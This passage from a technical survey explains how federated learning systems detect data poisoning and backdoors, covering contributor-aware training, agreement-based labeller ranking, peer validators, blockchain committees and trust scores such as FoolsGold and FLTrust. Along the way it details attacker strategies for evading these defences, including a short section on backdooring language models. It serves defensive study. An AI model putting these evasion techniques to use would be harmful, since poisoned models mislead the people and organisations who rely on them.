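The backdoor worked almost every time against ordinary training, but contributor-aware training made the trigger nearly useless. The 12.3% for CIFAR-10 consists largely of pictures that do belong to the attacker's target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. Contributor-aware training also had higher clean accuracy on two of the datasets, but this is weak evidence about the defence because Dawson and colleagues used a different network and training method for the comparison model.

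With three attackers, accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures was still about 92.5%, even though attackers had supplied the labels for three of the five models. Each attacker had its own trigger and target class, so the two uncompromised models could agree and outvote three compromised models that gave different wrong answers. If all three attackers had used the same trigger and target, they would probably have won the vote.

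The attackers were also easy to outvote because a model trained only on pictures labelled "aeroplane" will probably give that answer for everything. An attacker who labelled most of its pictures correctly would have a more accurate model, which would give clean pictures the same labels as the honest devices' models. Dawson and colleagues poisoned all of each attacker's data because this gives the strongest attack on ordinary training, but it may not be the strongest attack on their own method.

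Contributor-aware training removes the backdoor's effect without identifying the attacker or the poisoned samples. The defender could take a further step to identify them using the models it already has. With five contributors, the other four contributors' models could label each contributor's pictures, as in the example above. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 90% of an attacker's labels were false, so a score based on disagreement should have easily exposed the attacker, but Dawson and colleagues did not test this.

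The method also has to train a separate network on nearly all the data for every contributor. This is feasible with five organisations but hardly feasible with a million phones, each of which would have very few labelled samples.

### Ranking labellers by agreement

To combine the five models' answers, Dawson and colleagues use a ranking method that Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *OpinionRank*, designed for human labellers. Unlike the Dawid and Skene method, OpinionRank doesn't build an error table for each labeller. It only estimates which labellers are more reliable than others, from how often they agree:

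1. For each pair of labellers $i$ and $j$, calculate the share of items on which they agree, $A_{ij}$. Each labeller agrees fully with itself.
2. Turn each labeller's agreement shares into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{A_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{A_{ik}}}$$

3. Treat $P_{ij}$ as the chance that labeller $i$ recommends labeller $j$. Start with any labeller and keep following recommendations at random. The share of time spent at each labeller in the long run is its weight.
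4. Take a weighted vote on each item.

Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way, with links as recommendations. The weights form the dominant eigenvector of the table of probabilities. If there are more than two classes, OpinionRank repeats the procedure for each class and chooses the class with the highest score.

Suppose five labellers choose between two answers for each item. Four are right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the fifth is always wrong. The four agree with each other on 82% of items and with the fifth on 10%. Each of the four gets a weight of 21.4% and the fifth gets 14.4%, so the fifth keeps most of the 20% it would have in a simple majority vote. Because agreement shares lie between 0 and 1, one labeller's weight can never be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times another's. OpinionRank also lets the defender keep only the top-ranked labellers, which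 can remove the fifth's influence altogether.

The ranking helped a good deal on real data. In one dataset, 53 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 240 pictures showed a duck. Many of the pictures without ducks showed geese or grebes. OpinionRank labelled 86.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 75.4% for the next-best method.

Dawson and Polikar's simulations are less convincing. In one, 50 labellers were always right about the easy half of the pictures. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. OpinionRank's error rate was 0% with 25 bad labellers, 1% with 40 and 14% when all 50 were bad. A simple majority vote would have expected error rates of about 0%, 1.5% and 14%, so OpinionRank's weights made almost no difference.

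Dawson and Polikar also compare OpinionRank with results copied from an earlier paper, where majority voting had an error rate of 11.2%. They describe that test as having 25 good labellers for every bad one. But majority voting would almost never fail with that ratio, and an error rate near 11% is about what one would expect with 25 bad labellers for every good one. OpinionRank and majority voting were therefore probably tested on different crowds.

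These simulations also contain hardly any attackers. Most of the unreliable labellers are careless or unskilled. Only one simulation includes labellers who deliberately give wrong labels, and they make up 1% of its crowd.

### Finding one faulty classifier

Pairwise agreement can also show which labeller is at fault. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) considers $M$ classifiers that each answer the same $N$ yes-or-no questions. One classifier is faulty, and each of its answers is flipped at random with probability $\epsilon$. If a defender treated a contributor's labels as another classifier's answers, a contributor who flipped a share $\epsilon$ of them at random would look much like the faulty classifier.

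Shicht and Cassuto's simplest detector needs no prior information. It counts how often each classifier disagrees with the majority of the others and flags the one with the highest count. They derive its chance of success by treating the counts as normally distributed. Their analysis gives roughly the following results for a batch of 200 questions and four classifiers that are right 70% of the time before any flipping.

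| Share of answers flipped | Names the faulty classifier | Names a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 96% | 4% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When unpoisoned classifiers are right only 70% of the time, they often disagree with the majority too, which makes rare label flips hard to detect.

Another of their detectors uses the normal rate of agreement between each pair, which the defender might measure on earlier data. Let $p_{ij}$ be this rate and $\hat p_{ij}$ the rate in the current batch. The score for classifier $i$ is

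$$s_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{p_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}}{2p_{ij} - 1}$$

The faulty classifier's average score is $\epsilon$, the fraction of its answers that it flips, so the score also estimates how often it does so. Each sound classifier has an average score of $\epsilon/(M-1)$. Suppose four classifiers normally agree 82% of the time and one starts flipping 20% of its answers. Its agreement with the other three falls to about 69%, which gives it a score of 0.20. A sound classifier's agreement falls with only one of its three partners, so its score is about 0.07.

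Both of these detectors always accuse someone, even when all the classifiers are sound. A third avoids this by calculating how improbable each classifier's pattern of agreement would be if it were sound, and accusing the worst one only if this measure exceeds a threshold $\eta$. The chance of missing a faulty classifier is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measure for a faulty classifier, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean grows in proportion to the number of questions and the standard deviation only with its square root, so longer batches lead to fewer misses. With five classifiers that are right 80% of the time, one that flips 20% of its answers, and a threshold of 10, their formulas give a miss rate of about 9% for 500 questions and 0.4% for 1,000. Lowering the threshold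 would reduce misses but cause more false accusations.

These error rates assume that only one classifier is faulty, that its flips are random, and that the classifiers' mistakes are independent once the true label is known. The last assumption rules out inputs that several classifiers tend to get wrong together. Shicht and Cassuto also tested their simplest detector on four real neural networks that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. When flips were frequent, removing the network that the detector identified worked nearly as well as removing the faulty one.

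Training on flipped labels can also expose an attacker, because it makes the attacker's model worse at labelling. *BRFID* (2026) reports that, in a network intrusion detection experiment with three contributors, the attacker's model lost 15.6 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker flipped 60% of its labels. The paper proposes comparing all the contributors' models on a shared test set, which it says should expose attackers who flip at least 40% of their labels, but it does not measure detection rates. An attacker could avoid detection by training a second model on clean data and using that one whenever the others ask for labels.

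### What the devices have to share

In its basic form, peer labelling sends one device's samples to others, which defeats the purpose of federated learning if the samples are private photographs or messages. To keep the samples on the device, its peers can send it their models instead, or all the devices can label a separate public dataset and share only their labels.

Sending the model to the data avoids exposing the samples directly. *AntiFLipper* (2025) does this with a single shared global model. It compares the model's predictions with each contributor's own labels and treats a poor match as a sign of label flipping. In its saved test runs, it found all 40 attackers among 100 contributors on MNIST and all eight among 20 on CIFAR-10, without flagging any honest contributors. It took 9 to 18 rounds to find them all, depending on the dataset and how evenly the data was spread. The paper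 cautions against applying these results to contributors whose data differs more.

The global model combines what all the contributors have learned, so it takes the place of the separate peers. It also learns from the attackers' updates until they are detected, so an attacker majority could presumably make honest labels look wrong. In federated learning, only the contributor can see its own labels, so a dishonest one could lie about whether they match the global model's and escape detection unless the system could verify the match.

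Models can also reveal what data they were trained on. In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) measured this with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. On CIFAR-10 with four contributors, an attacker who saw a contributor's model parameters guessed correctly 79.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for an attacker who saw only the model's predictions on public images. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

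Their system, Cronus, therefore has contributors share predictions instead of parameters:

1. Each contributor trains its own model on its private data.
2. It uses the model to label a shared set of unlabelled public samples, giving a probability for each class, and sends these predictions to the server.
3. For each public sample, the server combines the predictions after removing outliers, and sends the result to everyone.
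4. Each contributor trains on its private data and on the public samples with the combined labels, then returns to step 2.

To remove outliers, the server finds the direction in which the predictions for a sample vary most and discards the predictions farthest from the average in that direction. It then repeats this with the rest. This works because attackers have to push in a common direction to shift the average, which increases the variation in that direction. For CIFAR-10, each prediction is only ten numbers that add up to one, whereas an update has hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, where an attacker can hide many small changes that together do serious damage.

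Chang and colleagues tested Cronus on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest contributors and 15 attackers. Their strongest attack lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.0%. With federated averaging, a single attacker lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 11.3%. With Bulyan, a method that filters outlying updates, four attackers lowered it from 89.0% to 75.6%. Cronus was the most robust, but without attackers it was about eight percentage points less accurate than federated averaging. Contributors still gained by taking part, because training alone gave an average accuracy of 66.8%.

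Later attacks did more damage. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) tested Cronus's way of combining predictions in a similar system with 20 contributors, nine of them attackers. The attackers could see the honest predictions and chose, for each picture, the class least like the honest answer. On CINIC-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.2% when every contributor was honest. Under attack, it fell to 65.9% with Cronus's filter and 45.9% with plain averaging.

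Cronus processes each public sample separately and keeps no record of which contributors gave outlying answers on the others. Roux and colleagues' own defence, ExpGuard, adds up each contributor's outlying answers over all samples and rounds, and gives less weight to contributors with many of them. It raised accuracy under the same attack to 79.2%.

They then designed an attack to evade such defences. For each picture, the attackers copy whichever honest contributor's prediction would do the most harm, so no single answer looks suspicious. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this attack lowered ExpGuard's accuracy from 66.8% to 46.4%, while a more obvious version lowered it to 62.1%. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against the hidden version.

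Sharing predictions also depends on suitable public data. If the public samples don't resemble the private ones, the predictions show little about what each contributor has learned. A backdoor won't show up in the predictions unless the public samples contain its trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoor may also have trouble spreading, since the other contributors learn only from those predictions, but the attacker's own model would still have it.

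### Poison that peers label correctly

Peer labelling checks for false labels, so it can catch a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog and labels it "aeroplane". It can't catch a clean-label attack, which alters the picture but not the label, because the peers' label, "dog", matches the supplied one and the server has no mismatch to flag.

Contributor-aware training may also be vulnerable to this kind of attack, because it hides an attacker's labels from the other models but still trains all of them on the attacker's pictures. An attacker could try to choose pictures that lead the models to teach themselves the wrong labels. Dawson and colleagues tested only visible patches with false labels.

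Accurate readings of a staged event, like the factory manager's in the air-quality example, cause the same problem. The air was clean during the event, so a peer would agree with the readings.

Peer labelling also needs a small set of possible labels. A document that trains a language model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase has no label for peers to dispute. Peers could judge whether the document looked normal, but that would only test whether it was unusual, and would also flag honest contributors who write in rare languages or about obscure subjects.

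## How can devices test one another's models, and what if the testers lie?

In federated learning, the server receives updates but has no data to test them on. It can measure how far apart two updates are, but it can't find out whether a model still recognises dogs. The devices can test this because each holds labelled examples. In peer verification, the server sends models to other devices, called validators, which test them on their own data and vote on whether to accept them. Validators test the model itself, so they can catch an attacker who holds clean data but tampers with the training. However, the server can't check the votes either, and the attacker may control some validators.

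### Testing updates in small groups

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed an early version of this method. Sending every update to several devices would take too much bandwidth, so the server tests averages instead:

1. The server shuffles the round's updates and averages them in small groups. Each average gives a "sub-model".
2. It sends each sub-model to a few validators, none of whom contributed to it.
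3. Each validator reports, class by class, whether the sub-model classifies its examples correctly. A yes-or-no answer stops a dishonest validator from reporting an absurdly high score.
4. The server reduces the weight of any sub-model that validators report as faulty, then combines the sub-models.

If $r$ of the $e$ validators report a sub-model, and $r$ is at least one, the server multiplies its weight by

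$$c = \max\left(0,\; v\left[1 - \left(\frac{2(r-1)}{e-2}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

where $v$ is the penalty for a single report, which Zhao and colleagues set at 0.5. With six validators, one report halves the weight, two reduce it to 0.375, and three remove the sub-model. With three validators, the number in their experiments, one report halves the weight and two remove the sub-model.

Grouping also makes one common attack easier to spot. In a round with 50 updates, an attacker can multiply a poisoned update by 50 so that averaging leaves it at full strength. In a group of five, the same update is ten times too strong and ruins the sub-model's accuracy. If the attacker multiplies by only five, the sub-model may pass the test, but averaging it with the other nine sub-models dilutes the backdoor to a tenth of its strength.

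Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty on a backdoor that made a classifier label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. One of ten sub-models carried the backdoor. Multiplying its weight by 0.75 did not stop the attack, but halving it cut the success rate to about 15%, and a second report cut the rate to about 10%. These figures apply after a validator has reported the poison. The paper does not state how often validators catch poisoned sub-models or wrongly report clean ones.

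The method also assumes that poison lowers accuracy on ordinary data. An attacker who preserves that accuracy gives the validators nothing to report.

### Looking for sudden changes between rounds

In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) look for changes in the mistakes a model makes on each class, because a new backdoor may alter them for one or two classes without changing overall accuracy.

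The server combines all the updates and sends the new model to ten randomly chosen devices, along with about 20 models from earlier rounds. Each validator runs all of them on its own data. For each class, it calculates how often each model misses examples of the class and how often the model wrongly assigns other examples to it. It then records how much each of these error rates changed from one model to the next.

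With ten classes, each step from one model to the next becomes a point with 20 coordinates. If the share of missed cars normally changes by less than one percentage point per round and then jumps by six, the latest point will lie far from the others. Validators measure this with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. A validator votes to reject the new model if the latest point is more isolated by this measure than the recent ones were on average. If enough validators do so, the server returns to the previous model.

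Andreina and colleagues simulated 100 devices that trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In each poisoned round, one of the ten contributors was malicious. The table shows results when rejection required five votes. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the devices and the server.

| Who validates | Poisoned rounds missed | Clean rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Server alone, with a small share of the data | 0% | 11.4–19.3% |
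| Ten devices | 0% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Ten devices and the server | 0% | 2.9–4.3% |

The perfect detection rates were measured on at most 15 attacks per setting, from five runs with three attacks each. They also depend on the number of past models. With 10 past models, the validators missed every attack on a handwriting dataset. With 30, devices validating without the server missed between 20% and 60% of attacks on the photographs.

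Andreina and colleagues also tried attackers who knew the method and adjusted their models until they passed on the attackers' own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three data splits, but the devices and the server together missed none. The attackers couldn't predict how their models would behave on other people's photographs.

The method can't be used until training has settled, because honest updates change the model too much before then. It also rejects whole rounds, so it discards the nine honest contributors' work along with the attacker's and doesn't identify which of the ten was malicious.

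### Looking inside each model

In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), validators test every contributor's model separately, examining both its answers and its activations, the numbers each layer of a neural network passes to the next. A backdoored model may classify every ordinary picture correctly, but Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can't add a backdoor without changing some of the model's activations.

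Each validator does the following:

1. It runs its own data through the current global model and every new model, and records the activations of every layer.
2. For each layer, it measures how far each new model has moved from the global model and divides this by the distance its own model has moved. It then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. A model that moved 10% further than the validator's own scores 0.01, and one that moved 50% further scores 0.25.
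3. It averages these scores by class and reduces them to one number per model, along the direction in which the models differ most.
4. It tests whether the numbers above the median follow the same distribution as those below it, and looks for outliers. If something looks wrong, it splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats this step until the tests find nothing suspicious.

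The validator then sends the server a list of votes, one for each model. The server combines the lists, removes the rejected models and averages the rest.

In the main experiment, nine of 20 devices were malicious, and CrowdGuard identified all nine without rejecting any honest device's model. It did equally well with 49 malicious devices out of 100. It failed only when training began from a random model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the table of results implies that it rejected every one. Either way, the backdoor did not take hold.

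Rieger and colleagues also tested the two earlier methods against attackers who trained their models to stay close to the global model. The backdoor worked 80% of the time without a defence, 100% of the time with Zhao and colleagues' method, and never with CrowdGuard. In a separate experiment with BaFFLe, it worked 80% of the time. Rieger and colleagues chose the attack and the settings, but the results fit the weakness of the earlier methods, which use only a model's final answers.

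### How often attackers control a committee

These results all depend on having enough honest validators. If the server picks validators at random, attackers will sometimes win more seats than their share of the devices. Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 devices, and $M$ of the 100 are malicious. The chance that attackers get at least six seats is

$$P = \sum_{i=6}^{10} \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{100-M}{10-i}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

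The table gives this chance and the chances of getting at least four or five seats.

| Malicious devices | At least 4 seats | At least 5 seats | At least 6 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 11.0% | 2.5% | 0.39% |
| 40 of 100 | 62.6% | 36.1% | 15.4% |

Attackers with six seats can decide any majority vote. Over 200 rounds, they would hold at least six seats about 0.8 times on average with 20 malicious devices and about 31 times with 40. Five seats are enough to block any decision that needs six votes, so if the server needs six votes to reject a model, five attackers can get a poisoned one accepted.

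Even four seats can be too many if some honest validators miss the poison. Suppose $m$ of $n$ validators are malicious, and a share $h$ of the honest ones notice a poisoned model. The quorum $q$, the number of votes needed to reject a model, has to satisfy

$$m < q \le h(n-m), \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad m < \frac{hn}{1+h}$$

The first inequality stops attackers from rejecting clean models on their own. The second lets the honest validators reject a poisoned model without the attackers' help.

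In the harder cases that Andreina and colleagues tested, about half of the ten validators detected the attack. With $h = 0.5$, the limit is 3.3 malicious validators. Four attackers would leave six honest validators, of whom only three would detect the poison, so the attackers could meet any quorum low enough for those three to meet. Andreina and colleagues derived this limit but ran no experiments with lying validators.

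### Filtering false approvals and false accusations

A malicious validator can approve a poisoned model or reject a clean one. Zhao and colleagues' penalties work better against false approvals than against false rejections, because one honest report against a sub-model halves its weight. Suppose a round has 100 contributors in groups of ten, with three validators per group. If ten contributors are malicious and one of them is in a given group, the chance that all three of that group's validators are also malicious is about 0.07%. With 40 malicious contributors, the chance rises to 7.8%.

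False accusations are much easier. With ten malicious contributors, a group of only honest contributors has a 30% chance of getting at least one malicious validator, who can halve its weight. It has a 3.2% chance of getting at least two, who can remove it. With 40 malicious contributors, the chance of removal is 42%. An attacker who only wants to slow training or exclude certain contributors may not need to poison anything.

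CrowdGuard's server groups the validators' complete lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. This avoids a problem with simple majority voting. Suppose nine of 20 validators are malicious and approve everything. If one of the 11 honest validators overlooks a poisoned model, only ten vote to reject it, one short of a majority.

Rieger and colleagues simulated this case. Majority voting removed 88.9% of the poisoned models when one honest validator made a mistake, and 77.8% when two did. The two-step filter removed all of them, even when some attackers approved everything and the rest rejected everything. It never removed an honest model in these tests.

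Attackers might do better by copying the honest list and changing one vote. Suppose nine attackers do this to protect one poisoned model, while three of the 11 honest validators each make a different mistake. If the first step fails to separate the attackers from the honest validators, the attackers' list will appear nine times and the correct one at most eight times, so the server will accept the poisoned model. The published tests do not include this case.

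All these filters need most validators to be honest. In CrowdGuard, every contributor in a round also validates, so the proportion of honest validators is the same as that of honest contributors. If only some devices have the necessary hardware, the server must pick a smaller group of validators and accept the risk that most of them are attackers.

### Choosing validators without a server

Without a central server, the devices also have to agree on who tests which update and what the result was. *Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) uses a blockchain for this, which is a shared ledger of linked blocks that lets every device check that nobody has altered the earlier ones. A device's chance of joining a committee depends on its stake, a score it earns by contributing to the training, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts.

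In each round:

1. Each device calculates its update and adds random noise supplied by several other devices.
2. A committee receives the noisy updates. Each member uses a method called Multi-Krum, which adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and rejects the updates with the highest totals.
3. Members sign the updates they accept. An update needs signatures from a majority of the committee.
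4. A second committee adds up the accepted updates without the noise. Each member holds only fragments of the updates, so no member can read an individual one.
5. The devices add the new model and the signatures to the ledger.

Step 2 compares updates with each other and doesn't test them on data. An earlier version of Biscotti used Reject on Negative Impact, which tests whether a contribution makes the model worse.

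The noise hides each update from the committee, but it could also hide poison. If an honest update is +0.25, an attacker could submit −0.75 with noise of +1.00. The committee would see +0.25, but the second committee would add −0.75 to the model. To prevent this, every device must fix its noise before training begins, and contributors must use noise from other devices.

Shayan and colleagues calculate that a committee of 26 keeps the chance of an attacker majority below 1% per round when attackers hold 30% of the stake. With a committee of three, the chance is about 22%. Even the larger size allows up to about one attacker-majority committee in 100 rounds.

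Shayan and colleagues tested Biscotti with committees of three and 26 members, while 30% of devices labelled handwritten 1s as 7s. With three members, the attackers often controlled the committee and accepted each other's updates. The model recovered later, as honest devices increased their share of the stake from 70% to 87%. With 26 members, the model learned as quickly per round as an ordinary federated model with no attackers. But 100 rounds took 266.7 minutes, about 13 times as long as the 20.8 minutes for ordinary federated learning. The model had only 7,850 parameters, and they warn that Biscotti might not work for models with millions. They did not test it against backdoors.

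### Agreeing on a judge

In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), the devices first choose a detector and then all use it to test every update. The organisation that requests the training must supply a clean public dataset for this.

Each device trains the initial network on part of the public data and records how the network's gradients (the directions in which training pushes its parameters) change from batch to batch. It summarises these changes in 45 statistics. After repeating this many times, it uses the results to train a "judge", a program that learns what normal training looks like and flags anything unusual.

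Every device then tests every judge on the rest of the public data. A judge passes if it classifies this clean data as normal. The devices encrypt their votes and decrypt only the totals, so no device can see how the others voted before casting its own vote. They use the judge with the most votes throughout training. In each round, every device runs every update through this judge and publishes a signed vote, and an update needs more than half of the votes to be accepted. Carney and colleagues report that this detects label flipping with high accuracy.

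The selection test checks only whether a judge accepts clean data, so a judge that accepts everything gets a perfect score. A malicious device could submit such a judge, and the honest devices would vote for it. Adding poisoned examples to the test would fix this, at least for the kinds of poisoning those examples cover.

The workload also grows quickly. If all 100 devices test all 100 updates, each round takes 10,000 tests.

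### What a ledger can prove

A ledger can prove which accounts signed a vote and that nobody has changed it since. Biscotti's ledger also lets anyone check that the published model includes exactly the updates the committee signed. It does this with commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. A simple commitment to a large secret number $x$ is $g^x$, calculated in a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards to $x$. Commitments to two numbers can be multiplied:

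$$g^{x} \times g^{y} = g^{x+y}$$

Anyone can therefore check a published sum against the two commitments without learning $x$ or $y$. Biscotti uses a more elaborate commitment that allows the same check for whole updates.

None of this proves that the training data was clean. A device that trains on flipped labels can commit to its update, collect signatures and appear on the ledger like any other. The signatures show only that a majority of the committee accepted the update, and the ledger records that decision accurately even if attackers controlled the committee.

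A published vote is more useful if others can repeat the test behind it. Other devices can't do this in BaFFLe or CrowdGuard, because each vote depends on the validator's private data. An honest validator with unusual data may vote differently from the rest, and nobody can tell its vote from a lie. In FIDELIS, every device has access to the updates, the judge and the test data, so any device can repeat the test and expose a false vote. But attackers can also run the test in advance and adjust a poisoned update until it passes. They can't do this reliably in BaFFLe, because they don't have the validators' data.

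### Testing models without exposing them

Validators learn most by testing individual models, but Chang and colleagues' experiment showed that those models can reveal which records they were trained on. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates, which also stops anyone from testing them.

In one common form of secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose devices A and B have honest updates of +0.25, and device C has a poisoned update of −0.25. A and B share the secret number 4, A and C share 9, and B and C share 2.

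| Device | Update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | +4 +9 | 13.25 |
| B | +0.25 | −4 +2 | −1.75 |
| C | −0.25 | −9 −2 | −11.25 |
| Sum | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct sum, but the last column doesn't show that C's update has the opposite sign from the others.

CrowdGuard uses trusted hardware to keep individual models private. Each device and the server run the tests in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read. Before sending a model, a device can verify that the enclave is running the right program. The enclave protects the models but does not guarantee honest votes, because a malicious owner can supply false test data. Rieger and colleagues also assume that the hardware is secure, although researchers have extracted data from enclaves.

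Biscotti's noise and commitments need no special hardware. An attacker can remove the noise from an update only by controlling every device that supplied the noise and at least one committee member. Shayan and colleagues calculate that this is very unlikely when ten devices supply noise for each update, even if attackers hold half of the stake. But too much noise hides poisoned updates from the committee. In their tests, Multi-Krum stopped working at the stronger privacy settings.

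In Zhao and colleagues' system, the server sees individual updates, but validators see only group averages with added noise. Larger groups give more privacy but dilute a poisoned update, making it harder to detect. The server could also use secure aggregation within each group, as in Cao and colleagues' method, but then it could not inspect a suspicious update and would have to trust the validators' reports.

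BaFFLe tests only the combined model, so it works with ordinary secure aggregation. SafeNet tests individual models inside a secure computation, which suits a few organisations better than a large number of phones.

| Approach | Who can read an individual model | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware (CrowdGuard) | Its owner, unless the hardware fails | Special processors; 29.5 seconds to test 20 models, compared with 18.1 outside the enclave |
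| Noise and commitments (Biscotti) | Its owner, unless enough devices collude | About 13 times the training time of ordinary federated learning |
| Group averages (Zhao and colleagues) | Its owner and the server | Honest updates lose weight along with a poisoned one in the same group |
| Combined model (BaFFLe) | Its owner, with secure aggregation | A rejected round wastes every update; about 200 MB of downloads per validator |

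Only CrowdGuard and Biscotti can reject one contributor's update while hiding it from everyone else. The other two either provide less privacy or cannot identify the attacker.

### Applying these tests to language models

Zhao, Andreina, Rieger and their colleagues tested their methods on small classifiers, and the methods would be much harder to use on a language model. The models in the BaFFLe experiments took up about 10 MB each. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a new BaFFLe validator would have to download about 280 GB to get 20 past models. In CrowdGuard, each of 20 validators would have to download the other 19 contributors' models, or 266 GB per round. If the contributors trained only a small add-on with 1% as many parameters, each of these downloads would shrink to about 3 GB.

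The measurements would also have to change, because BaFFLe's validators count errors by class and a language model's output has no fixed set of classes. Validators could measure how well the model predicts their own text and compare the results by language or subject. This might reveal an update that damaged the model in one area, but it would probably miss a backdoor like the one in Souly and colleagues' study unless a validator's text contained the trigger phrase.

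Checking activations might work better, since it doesn't depend on the final output. But CrowdGuard's results come from two datasets of small images, and in its main experiment each attacker poisoned 10% of its data. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed only 250 poisoned documents, and an attack that small might change the activations on ordinary text too little for validators to notice.

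## How is a trust score computed, and what can it miss?

Testing models on other devices uses a lot of bandwidth and depends on honest votes. A server that can see individual updates can instead judge them itself and give each contributor a trust score, a number that determines how much weight the contributor gets or whether the server excludes it. The score may depend on how closely an update resembles other contributors' updates or one the server trusts, how the contributor behaved in earlier rounds, or whether the update improves the model. Ordinary secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't compute any of these scores.

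### Looking for two groups of updates

An update to a neural network is a long list of numbers, and poisoned data changes only some of them noticeably. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, proposed a defence that first finds those numbers:

1. For each number in the update, the server sorts the contributors into two clusters by their values. It keeps the number as evidence if the centres of the clusters are farther apart than a threshold.
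2. For each number it keeps, it marks the contributors in the smaller cluster as suspicious.
3. It excludes every contributor that it marked on more than half of these numbers, and trains the model again without them.

In Auror's main experiment, 30 contributors held 2,000 handwritten digits each. Each malicious contributor filled its whole dataset with copies of one digit under a false label, such as 7s labelled as 8s. When 30% of contributors were malicious, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on average. Auror found every malicious contributor when they made up 10% to 30% of the group, and the retrained model made the attacker's chosen mistake less than 5% of the time. In the test with 7s and 8s, the server kept 64 numbers, all from the network's final layer. Two honest contributors fell into the smaller cluster on three of the 64, far below the limit of half.

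Attackers can escape detection by poisoning less of their data. When 20% of contributors were malicious and each mislabelled 5s as 3s in 14% of its data, Auror detected none of them, and the model read 34% of 5s as 3s. Shen and colleagues consider this error rate too low to achieve the attacker's goal, but it would be a serious fault in most systems. The result also depends on the threshold in step 1, which they set at 0.02 for digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs. A defender with new data would have to find a suitable value.

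### Penalising updates that are too alike

Auror treats the smaller cluster as suspicious, so an attacker with enough accounts can make the honest contributors look suspicious instead. FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, is designed for an attacker who controls many accounts. These accounts all serve the same goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than those of honest devices, which learn from different data. FoolsGold adds up each device's updates over past rounds, compares these totals for every pair of devices, and lowers the weight of any device that closely resembles another.

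This defence measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In simplified form, a device's weight is one minus its highest similarity to any other device. Suppose five honest devices each have a highest similarity of 0.3 and ten fake ones each have 0.98. Each honest device gets a weight of 0.7 and each fake one gets 0.02. The attacker controls two-thirds of the devices but only about 5% of the total weight, so the defence doesn't need an honest majority.

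A lone attacker has no accomplice sending similar updates. If its highest similarity to any other device is 0.1, it gets a weight of 0.9, more than any honest device. With five honest devices, its share of the total weight would be 20%, compared with 17% under equal weighting. An attacker with many devices can also vary their updates to make them less alike. Honest devices with nearly the same data lose weight.

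*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) tested FoolsGold on pictures of road surfaces. Of 100 simulated vehicles, 30 were malicious and labelled water-covered roads as dry. With no attack, one of the networks correctly classified 78.0% of pictures of these roads. The attack lowered this to 29.7% with plain averaging and 34.8% with FoolsGold. The attackers shared a goal but held different pictures, so their updates may not have been similar enough for FoolsGold to suppress.

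### Comparing updates with one the server trusts

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, uses a root dataset, a small clean dataset that the server holds as a reference. In each round:

1. The server trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset. This produces a trusted update $\Delta_0$.
2. It gives each device $k$, which sent update $\Delta_k$, a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between the two updates, and replaces negative scores with zero:

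$$s_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

3. It stretches or shrinks every device's update to the length of the trusted one, so that nobody gains influence by sending a larger update:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

4. It adds the average of these rescaled updates to the model, weighted by trust score:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k \tilde\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

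If every score is zero, the server applies its own update instead.

Suppose four devices have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2. The trusted update has a length of 1, and device D sends an update ten times as long. The last two columns show the length of each device's contribution to the change in the model.

| Device | Similarity | Trust score | Weight | Length sent | Contribution, plain average | Contribution, FLTrust |
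|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 47.4% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.474 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 42.1% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.421 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
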